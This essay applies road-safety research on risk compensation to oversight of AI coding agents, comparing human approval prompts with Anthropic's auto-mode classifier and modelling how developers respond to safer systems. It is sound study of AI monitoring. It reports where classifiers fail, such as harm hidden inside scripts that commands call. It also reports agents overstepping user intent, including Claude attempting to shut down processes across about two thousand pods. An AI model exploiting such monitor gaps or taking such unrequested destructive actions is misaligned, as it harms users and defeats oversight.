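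Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

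The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People sometimes propose having a human check what the software lets through. Here that would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been harder than average for people too.

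The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Security researchers use the term *approval fatigue* for people looking less closely at each request as they approve more of them. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

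Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with this. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent the company reported in March. A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

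A measure's overall protection is roughly the share of occasions when it is in force multiplied by the share of dangers it stops on those occasions. If prompts are in force in 75 per cent of sessions and stop 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in those sessions, they stop about 10 per cent overall. This estimate combines a laboratory result with field data and assumes that danger is spread evenly across sessions. It also leaves out the standing permissions, which would lower it.

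### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was justifying a product decision it had already made. It wanted agents to work longer without interruption, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company chose the test, the commands and what to publish.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own customer database was at stake would probably look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. I expect the figure for working developers to be somewhat higher than 13.6 per cent, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier.

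The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. From May to June 2026, Anthropic collected sessions flagged by its safety pipeline from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a database serving real customers, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

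Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and this alone could produce the gap. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions each include six with serious harm, so both modes are equally safe. If the pipeline flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the harmful share is 6.3 per cent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of flagged auto-mode sessions. The pipeline might flag more auto-mode sessions because they run longer, for example. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have had riskier work. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much better evidence.

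The classifier also let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and it may do worse on agents' actual mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The company said then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, though the August experiment suggests that few people do.

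In a weblog post, the software developer Willison (2026) called for independent confirmation of Anthropic's related results on attacks hidden in web pages and files. One independent test of auto mode had a less favourable result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave an agent 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, such as a leaked password. Harm followed in 19.7 per cent of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8 per cent with auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter. The researchers used another company's model as the classifier, so their result does not directly test the 89 per cent figure.

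A classifier that reads only the text of a command cannot determine what the command will do. An instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a script that the command calls. In a test of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside tools that a command calls, 62.7 per cent ended in harm under auto mode, against 71.6 per cent without any approval.

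Wu, Chen and colleagues then built a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A second model reviews a short report of what changed, and the system undoes the command if that model rejects it. Harm fell to 6.7 per cent on the first set of tasks and 7.8 per cent on the second, and the system blocked only 1 per cent of harmless look-alikes. All of these protections are equally passive for the user, so an analyst can use the grade to judge whether a measure will be in force, but can only learn how much harm it stops by testing it.

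### Other studies of people checking AI

Many organisations still rely on people for this work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. There is fairly little evidence on how well people do it, and what exists is recent. In October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) stated that nobody had yet studied how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they work.

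The closest laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), concerns finished code instead of commands. Its 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor way to find out whether they checked the code.

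Participants' attention seemed to rise and fall quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These samples are very small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. The more reliable finding is that participants spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and under 6 on those where they missed it.

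Some of these results are more favourable to human review. Success rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants saw the results of their earlier solutions, although practice may explain part of the rise. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The 39 per cent rate is almost three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these participants had only a handful of decisions to make, with several minutes for each.

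Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not seem to review all of its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61 per cent. A developer can read every line an agent writes and still approve a command that deletes a folder without looking at it closely, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

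Knowing about the danger did not help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers and their own accounts of their habits, so it does not establish that bad news makes people careless. But it also does not support the idea that a company can fix approval fatigue with an awareness campaign, and the result is similar to that of the television campaign for seat belts.

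Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes, were less likely to approve dangerous commands without reading them. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Why users read plans but not permissions

Plans are an exception in Anthropic's own data. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The same people evidently stopped to read the plans, even though they clicked through commands.

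Several differences could explain this. A plan typically comes once for a whole piece of work and covers what the user cares about. Rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't done anything yet. A permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step, and the answer is nearly always yes.

Many users probably rejected plans because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design, not because they had spotted a danger. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing plans is therefore a promising way to stop an agent that sets off in the wrong direction, but it is doubtful protection against a single destructive command within a sensible plan.

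Human attention is limited, so a designer has to choose where to use it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that safety peaked when the software referred only some actions to a person, because reviewers tired when it referred everything. Anthropic's figures show that the selection can miss most dangerous commands and still help. If people catch 5 per cent of dangerous commands when they see every prompt, and 17 per cent of those they are shown when they see only a few, then showing them a few is better as long as the selection includes at least three in ten of the dangerous commands. Both policies let most dangerous commands through, but an active measure works better when people rarely have to use it.

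After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. An analyst should record this fallback as a separate, active measure, because it involves the user only when the agent keeps attempting things the classifier rejects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Where a person has to stay in the loop, the organisation can at least check whether they are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also suggests watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. These checks turn a device problem into a management one, because someone has to run them and act on the results.

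### Where active measures do better

Road safety shows that active measures can work, though people can take Haddon's preference for passive ones too far and conclude that active ones never do. Motorcycle helmet laws roughly doubled helmet use. If the riders who began wearing helmets because of the laws were in at least as much danger as those who already wore them, the laws also at least doubled the number of lives that helmets saved.

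Graduated driving licences are another example. A new teenage driver first drives with a supervising adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers. Salam, Arshad and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, combined five studies and found 19 per cent fewer crashes, with a margin of error from 12 to 25 per cent. They rated the evidence low quality because only two of the five studies were randomised trials. Teenagers must follow the rules on every trip, but the rules remove the most dangerous trips rather than relying on better judgement during them.

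The same review found that school lessons had no measurable effect on seat-belt or helmet use, but it lists minimum drinking ages and laws on seat belts, child seats and helmets among the measures supported by existing evidence. This fits the ranking of legal requirements above persuasion. An AI company can draw the same distinction between advising staff to review an agent's plan and preventing the agent from starting until a named person has approved it.

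Some hazards also have no good passive fix. Salam and colleagues pooled 15 studies of sports injuries, most of them about training, warm-up exercises or protective equipment, and found about a third fewer injuries. Training, which athletes must do themselves, significantly reduced injuries per hour of play, while equipment such as headgear did not, although both helped when injuries were counted in other ways.

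For AI agents, the closest equivalent is knowing what the user wants. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up" a set of proposed changes may or may not mean that the agent can overwrite the changes' history. Engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version that did more good than harm. Only the user can settle the question, so the agent has to ask, though a classifier can reduce how often it does.

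Relying on automatic protection can also leave people less able to help when it fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast automated systems may gradually lose the skills the job requires.

Finally, automatic protection takes choices away from people. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 250 actions a day would see about one wrong block a day. In the test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the agent completed 57.4 per cent of tasks safely with no approval step and 44.0 per cent under auto mode. The two ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference. Auto mode also blocks sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user with a good reason to send them must run the command personally or leave the mode.

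That way out keeps auto mode a default rather than a requirement. Developers who know better can use it, but so can those who are merely impatient. How free developers should be to opt out depends largely on who would bear the harm. A programmer who risks only a private project has a fair claim to switch the protection off, but that claim is much weaker when the agent has access to other people's medical records.

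## Checking whether users take more risk once protected

A protection can work without any effort from users and still leave them little safer, because they may take more risks once they have it. A driver with better brakes can brake later, and a programmer whose AI agent has better safeguards can leave it running overnight. The third step of the procedure is to estimate how much of a measure's safety gain users will offset this way.

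### Peltzman's claim and his critics

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had offset virtually all the gain from the car-safety rules of the 1960s by taking more risks. The rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy. Engineering studies implied that without such devices 20 per cent more people would die on the roads each year, but Peltzman found that the rules had not lowered the death rate at all.

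Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, gave an economic reason to doubt the engineers' figures. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want to arrive sooner or enjoy themselves. If a crash becomes less likely to kill them, driving fast is less dangerous, so they may choose to drive faster. The theory predicts the direction of this response but not its size, so a driver might give up a tenth of the new safety or all of it.

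Peltzman measured the response with accident figures from 1947 to 1972, according to a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006). He estimated how the death rate before the rules depended on income, alcohol, speed, young drivers and other factors. He then projected the rate forward and compared the projection with the actual rate. The rules seemed to have saved no lives. More pedestrians died than projected, and more crashes damaged only property, as one would expect if people drove faster in safer cars.

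A result like this depends heavily on the projection. By the engineers' figures, 120 people would have died without the rules for every 100 who did. A projection that was a sixth too low would have matched the actual deaths and hidden the whole benefit.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains H. C. Joksch's attack on Peltzman's projection and Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Leon Robertson, Haddon's colleague, objected to the death rates Peltzman had used. He adjusted the model to account for motorcycles in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) and found that the rules had reduced deaths.

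Later data gave little support to Peltzman's claim about pedestrian deaths, the most distinctive part of his case. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) drew on records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile than older cars. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, although they should have had more if protection had made their drivers more reckless.

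Economists who repeated Peltzman's analysis mostly found a smaller response than he had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. In the early 1990s, however, Garbacz concluded that drivers in New Zealand had offset part of the benefit of wearing seat belts, and he found no significant effect of American belt laws on total deaths.

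Peltzman no longer defends his estimate. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still stands by the theory, and says his critics accept it too and argue only about the size of the response in particular cases.

That argument is hard to settle because every kind of data has a flaw. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting but had used national or state totals, which cannot show what individual drivers did. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that police reports cover only drivers who crashed, and so omit the crashes that a safety device or a careful driver prevented. Experiments on test tracks and in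 simulators remove the danger and expense that make people careful. Maheshri and Winston now regard totals as the more credible source, but only for the few questions totals can answer.

### Evans's formula

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, proposed a way to describe these responses without deciding in advance what causes them. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from one of his books, gives the formula:

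actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if everyone behaves as before, and f is the *feedback parameter*, which measures how users respond. Suppose engineers expect a new guardrail to prevent 10 per cent of deaths among drivers who hit it. If f is 0, it prevents 10 per cent; if f is -0.4, 6 per cent; and if f is -1, none. If f is below -1, deaths increase. If f is above 0, people become more careful and the guardrail prevents more than 10 per cent.

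Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies that researchers know why people changed their behaviour. The objection is fair, and it matters for AI, where people may delegate more tasks simply because the software interrupts them less.

Evans judged that f for seat-belt laws is near 0, between -0.1 and 0.2. Deaths had fallen about as much as expected from how well belts work and how many more people wore them. On a test track, drivers did not change their speed when they put a belt on or took it off. Some drivers may have become more careful, because fastening a belt reminded them that they could crash.

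Other researchers disagree. In a Dutch motorway experiment that Vrolix describes, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when made to wear one. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after the British belt law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause. If drivers caused the extra deaths, the formula gives a worse result for all road users than for car drivers alone, so an analyst has to state whose harm f covers.

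Researchers in Sweden secretly measured cars' speeds on a curve. Cars with studded tyres went faster, but not by enough to use up all the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid and f was between -1 and 0. Evans and a colleague found a larger response in an experiment on acceleration. A more powerful car gave drivers an extra half-second of safety when they pulled out in front of oncoming traffic, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. This used up about three-quarters of the gain, so f was about -0.74.

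**Anti-lock brakes** stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. One German analyst expected them to cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. Researchers in Munich then assigned taxi drivers at random to cars with and without them. Random assignment mattered because riskier drivers may be more likely to buy a car with better brakes. The drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and were less cautious on snow and ice. They had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but the total number did not change, so f was close to -1.

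Measured by the number of crashes, f was about -1. Evans placed it between -1 and 0 because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. But Vrolix reports that the researchers later analysed a year of the company's accidents and found no difference in severity, which would put f back near -1.

**For painted crosswalks, f was below -1.** Over five years in San Diego, cars struck 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but cars still struck about twice as many pedestrians there relative to use. Evans thought the paint made people feel safer without making drivers more careful.

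The effect is not universal. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked vs Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* covers 1,000 painted sites and 1,000 similar unpainted ones. On two-lane roads, paint made no difference. On busy roads with more than two lanes, the painted sites were more dangerous, and the biggest difference was in crashes where one driver stopped for a pedestrian and a driver in the next lane did not. Some pedestrians may have stopped looking once the first car had stopped. A stopped car also blocks the view, so carelessness may not be the whole explanation.

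A very negative f can be misleading. If engineers had expected the paint to prevent 10 per cent of collisions and the number doubled instead, f would be -11. If they had expected it to prevent half, f would be -3, even though the same number of people were injured. It is best to report the actual change in harm next to f.

### Helmets, face coverings and HIV drugs

Some psychologists expected people, as a general rule, to cancel out added protection by taking more risk. Gerald Wilde argued that each person has a target level of risk and, like a thermostat, adjusts their behavior to return to it. His supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply while drivers felt unsafe, and accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. But the theory can fit any result. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) repeats an objection by the road-safety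 researcher Rune Elvik that supporters can say people kept their target if accidents stay the same, and that the target changed if accidents fall.

Health researchers have since tested the weaker idea, that people offset some of a protection, with mixed results.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. About half wore the supposed tracker on a bicycle helmet, and the rest wore it on a baseball cap. Participants pumped up balloons on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing everything if the balloon burst. On balloons that did not burst, helmet wearers averaged 40 pumps and cap wearers 31, although the helmet offered no protection in the game.

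The experiment isolates the effect of the helmet well, but more pumping was not necessarily reckless. Balloons burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps. If every point was equally likely, stopping at 64 pumps earned the most on average, and the people in helmets came closer to that number.

Studies of actual cycling are less worrying. In a Norwegian downhill experiment, habitual helmet wearers rode more slowly without a helmet, but other riders did not speed up when they put one on. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) reviews further studies with mixed results. In some, men rode faster in helmets or regular wearers took more risks, but a meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of harmful side effects.

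Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. One laboratory study also measured the distance people kept when masks were not involved. Participants stood at about that distance from people with masks and further away from people without them. They were therefore no less careful than usual around masks, although comparing only the masked and unmasked conditions would suggest compensation.

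Even where people move closer, they may keep most of a mask's benefit. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes this compensation as "at best partial".

The debate has been most heated over HIV prevention. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid infection, and critics feared that its users would give up condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) argues that this fear has delayed a treatment that works. One review it cites found that PrEP protected every group studied and found no sign that users took more risks, although participants had also received counselling. Another suggested that some users had more sex without condoms, perhaps mainly those who already had sex without them. About half of the 41 participants interviewed in a British trial reported taking more risks.

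These findings are compatible because the drug is effective enough to offset some extra exposure to HIV. It does not protect against syphilis or gonorrhoea, so any harm from users taking more risk should show up in the rates of those infections. Recorded infections did rise among users, partly because clinics tested them more often. In one analysis, a quarter of participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the infections.

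Vertlib and colleagues found a similar concentration among drivers. They matched every speeding ticket Israeli police issued in 2018 to 2.6 million cars. Car models with warning systems, such as those for leaving a lane or getting too close to the car ahead, had roughly 11 to 14 per cent more tickets than comparable models without them. When the researchers accounted for parking tickets, as a sign of willingness to break rules, the effect appeared only among models whose drivers broke rules often. Buyers of these cars may also differ in other ways. Still, an average f of -0.1 could mean that everyone became slightly less careful, or that a few people became much less careful.

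Full offset is therefore possible but uncommon. Apart from Peltzman's disputed result, the clearest cases are the Munich taxis and a railway crossing where drivers approached faster after a better view of the track made it feel safer. The measures that backfired include painted crosswalks and an Israeli traffic light that blinked green before it changed. Nearly all of these measures changed what people could see or do at the moment of danger. Seat-belt laws are harder to judge. Evans found almost no offset, but Vrolix describes two comparisons of American states, one by Garbacz, that did not find that the laws lowered total deaths. States with and without such laws may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence of full offset. Helmets, face coverings and PrEP have not shown full offset. Masliah similarly concludes that adaptation generally reduces safety gains without eliminating them.

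### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, whose lecture on risk compensation the first section introduced, suggested four conditions for expecting it:

1. People notice the measure.
2. It affects them, physically or mentally.
3. They have a motive to change their behaviour.
4. They are free to change it.

He thought people are unlikely to compensate if one condition is missing. Steel beams inside a car door fail the first condition because hardly any drivers know they are there. Better brakes meet all four, because drivers feel the difference on the first hard stop, want to arrive sooner, and rarely encounter police on the way.

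Gamble and Walker's experiment partly challenges the first condition, because nobody had told the participants that the helmet was safety equipment. But they could feel it on their heads, so it hardly counts as an invisible measure.

The conditions help to separate AI protections that look equally passive:

| Change | Do users notice? | Does it affect them? | Have they a motive? | Are they free to change? |
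|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode replaces approval prompts | Yes, at once | Yes, the interruptions stop | Yes, they get more done | Mostly, unless an employer sets limits |
| The developer improves the classifier behind auto mode | Hardly | Slightly, if it blocks different actions | Yes | Mostly |
| Training makes the agent less destructive, without an announcement | Not at first | Only as failures become rarer | Yes | Mostly |
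| The developer advertises the same training as a safety improvement | Yes | Yes, they feel safer | Yes | Mostly |

Users nearly always have a motive to take more risk, because they use agents to save time. Developers have more influence over what users notice, and employers have more influence over how free users are to take that risk. For example, a company can let its agents run unattended on test systems but not on the database that serves its customers.

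Hidden changes to a model or its classifier meet fewer of the conditions than advertised ones, so users will probably offset less of their benefit by taking more risk. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases, then strengthened the classifier against them. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Hardly any users would have noticed the difference while working, or had reason to hand over bigger tasks.

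This advantage probably fades. Drivers soon learn how well new brakes work, and people who go months without losing a file will come to trust their agent even if nobody tells them it has improved. Keeping changes secret also makes it harder for users to decide what to check, because that depends on how reliable the system is. A developer can publish test results without presenting them as a reason to relax.

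The worst case is when users are told that the software protects them more than it does. The psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg distinguished how safe people are from how safe they feel, and argued that traffic becomes more dangerous when people's sense of safety grows faster than their actual safety. A badly tested filter with a reassuring name could have this effect on AI users, as the painted crosswalks seem to have had on pedestrians.

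### Do AI users delegate more?

When Anthropic announced auto mode, it encouraged people to hand over more work, writing that the mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks. Nuro, a self-driving company, uses it for research agents that work overnight and return finished code changes in the morning. The 25 per cent rise in code changes among business customers also suggests that users are handing over more work.

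This is good evidence that protected users delegate more, but not that they do so because they feel safer. Auto mode removes the prompts and adds the classifier at the same time, so people could get more done simply because nothing interrupts them. Those who switched may also have already been more productive developers.

Users were already becoming less careful before auto mode became the default. In June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users with standing permissions was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. The classifier gave those engineers protection they had not had before. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions while it runs.

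Some direct evidence suggests that people check less when things go well. In the small laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' attention seemed to drop after a single task that went well. Research on cars that do some of the driver's watching suggests the same.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is probably a closer comparison for AI agents than a seat belt because it takes over part of the driver's job. In a test-track study that Vrolix describes, 18 drivers had to press the brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. They did so within a safe time about a third less often with cruise control on. In a simulator study, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. Such a system is meant to let drivers pay somewhat less attention. This does no harm as long as the system monitors the road better than the driver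 did, but it is dangerous in situations the system can't handle.

### Working out the break-even

An analyst seldom knows f before a measure is released, but can calculate the *break-even exposure*, which is how many times as often people would have to run a risk to cancel the protection's benefit. It equals the share of dangers that got through before the protection, divided by the share that gets through with it.

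In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people missed 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0 per cent. At those rates, auto mode would break even with manual approval, letting through the same number of dangerous commands, if agents attempted about 7.8 times as many. In the flagged sessions from real use, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent under manual approval and 2.4 per cent under auto mode, which gives a break-even of about 2.6.

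The 25 per cent rise in code changes can serve as a rough proxy for extra exposure. Let r be the share of the old harm that remains if use stays the same, and k the factor by which use grows. The expected reduction is 1 - r and the actual reduction is 1 - kr, so Evans's formula gives

f = -(k - 1) × r / (1 - r)

For the experiment, r is 11.0/86.4, or about 0.13. If k is 1.25, the expected reduction falls from 87 to 84 per cent, and f is about -0.04. For the flagged sessions, r is about 0.38, so the same k lowers the reduction from 62 to 52 per cent, and f is about -0.15. Users keep most of the gain in both cases.

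The independent tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, which used another company's model as the classifier, give a less comfortable answer:

| Comparison | Before | After | Break-even exposure | f if use rises 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers: dangerous commands missed | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 | -0.04 |
| Anthropic's flagged sessions: serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6 | -0.15 |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues: tasks ending in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 1.3 | -0.76 |
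| The same researchers: harm hidden inside tools | 71.6% | 62.7% | 1.1 | -1.76 |

In the last two rows, "before" means no approval step, so they apply best to people who had already switched the prompts off. Every row assumes the same response from users, and only the quality of the protection differs. The weaker the protection, the less extra use it takes to cancel its benefit. Where the harm is hidden inside a tool, 25 per cent more use would leave these users worse off than they were without the classifier.

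The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that longer tasks may carry more serious harms. An agent that works overnight can build on its own mistakes, and it often needs wider access than one that fixes a single file. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped Claude, but it misses some commands, and a miss in that session would have done far more harm than a miss in a ten-minute task.

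To allow for this, the analyst can multiply the growth in use by the growth in average damage and compare the product with the break-even. If use rises by 25 per cent and each harm that gets through is three times as bad, the product is 1.25 × 3 = 3.75. That is well below the break-even of 7.8 but above the 2.6 from the session figures, so on those figures auto mode would do more damage than manual approval.

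Anthropic's published figures cannot rule this out. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, where 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company, and counted sessions that scored 7 or more, so the 2.4 per cent figure would stay the same if every 7 became a 10. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic reports auto mode did better at every level it tested.

Code changes are also a poor measure of exposure, because one change may take an agent five commands or five hundred, and people may choose riskier tasks without completing more of them. The average could hide a small group who hand over far more than everyone else, like the drivers with many tickets. The f for users also doesn't include how AI companies respond, and they may release more dangerous systems once they have a better safeguard.

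The experiment with testers could not have measured whether users take more risk once protected, because the testers had no projects of their own to hand over. A developer could measure this as the Munich trial did, by giving the protection to a random half of customers and recording how long each customer's agents run, how much access they get and how much damage they do. The developer could also improve a classifier for everyone but announce the improvement to only a random half. The difference between the halves would show how much more risk people take because they believe they are safer. This would only require delaying an announcement to some customers, whereas a similar HIV trial would have been unethical because researchers would have had to mislead people about a deadly infection.

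## Checking whether developers take more risk once systems are safer

A developer can respond to a better safeguard by releasing a system it would otherwise have held back, and that decision can affect far more people than a single careless user can. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, which may make a company comfortable releasing a more capable and perhaps more dangerous one. Evans's feedback parameter f also describes this response. But nobody can measure it in developers the way the Munich researchers measured it in taxi drivers, because there are few leading developers and no one can assign safeguards to them at random. The evidence is mostly mathematical models, plus one online experiment and company announcements from late 2026.

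### One developer deciding how much to release

The economist Philip Trammell built a deliberately simple model of this response. A developer releases a system that either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. C stands for how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, and S for the amount of safety work behind it. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is

P = exp(-C/S)

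This equals 1 when C is zero, falls as capability grows and rises with safety work. It depends only on the ratio of safety work to capability, so doubling safety work lets the developer deploy twice the capability at the same risk.

If the system is safe, it is worth C + k to the developer, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

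exp(-C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second term by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

C = S - k

If S is less than k, the developer releases nothing dangerous at all.

Let k be 1. With S at 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 0.61. If researchers double safety work, S, to 4, the developer triples capability, C, to 3, and survival falls to 0.47. This is a sound choice by the developer's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. If it had kept C at 1, the risk of catastrophe would have fallen from 39 to 22 per cent. Instead the risk rose to 53 per cent, so f is about -1.8.

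The result depends on k. If the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. When k is above zero, which is surely the usual case, more safety work lowers survival once S is large enough for the developer to release anything.

The model so far assumes that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that something stops C from going above 1:

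| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

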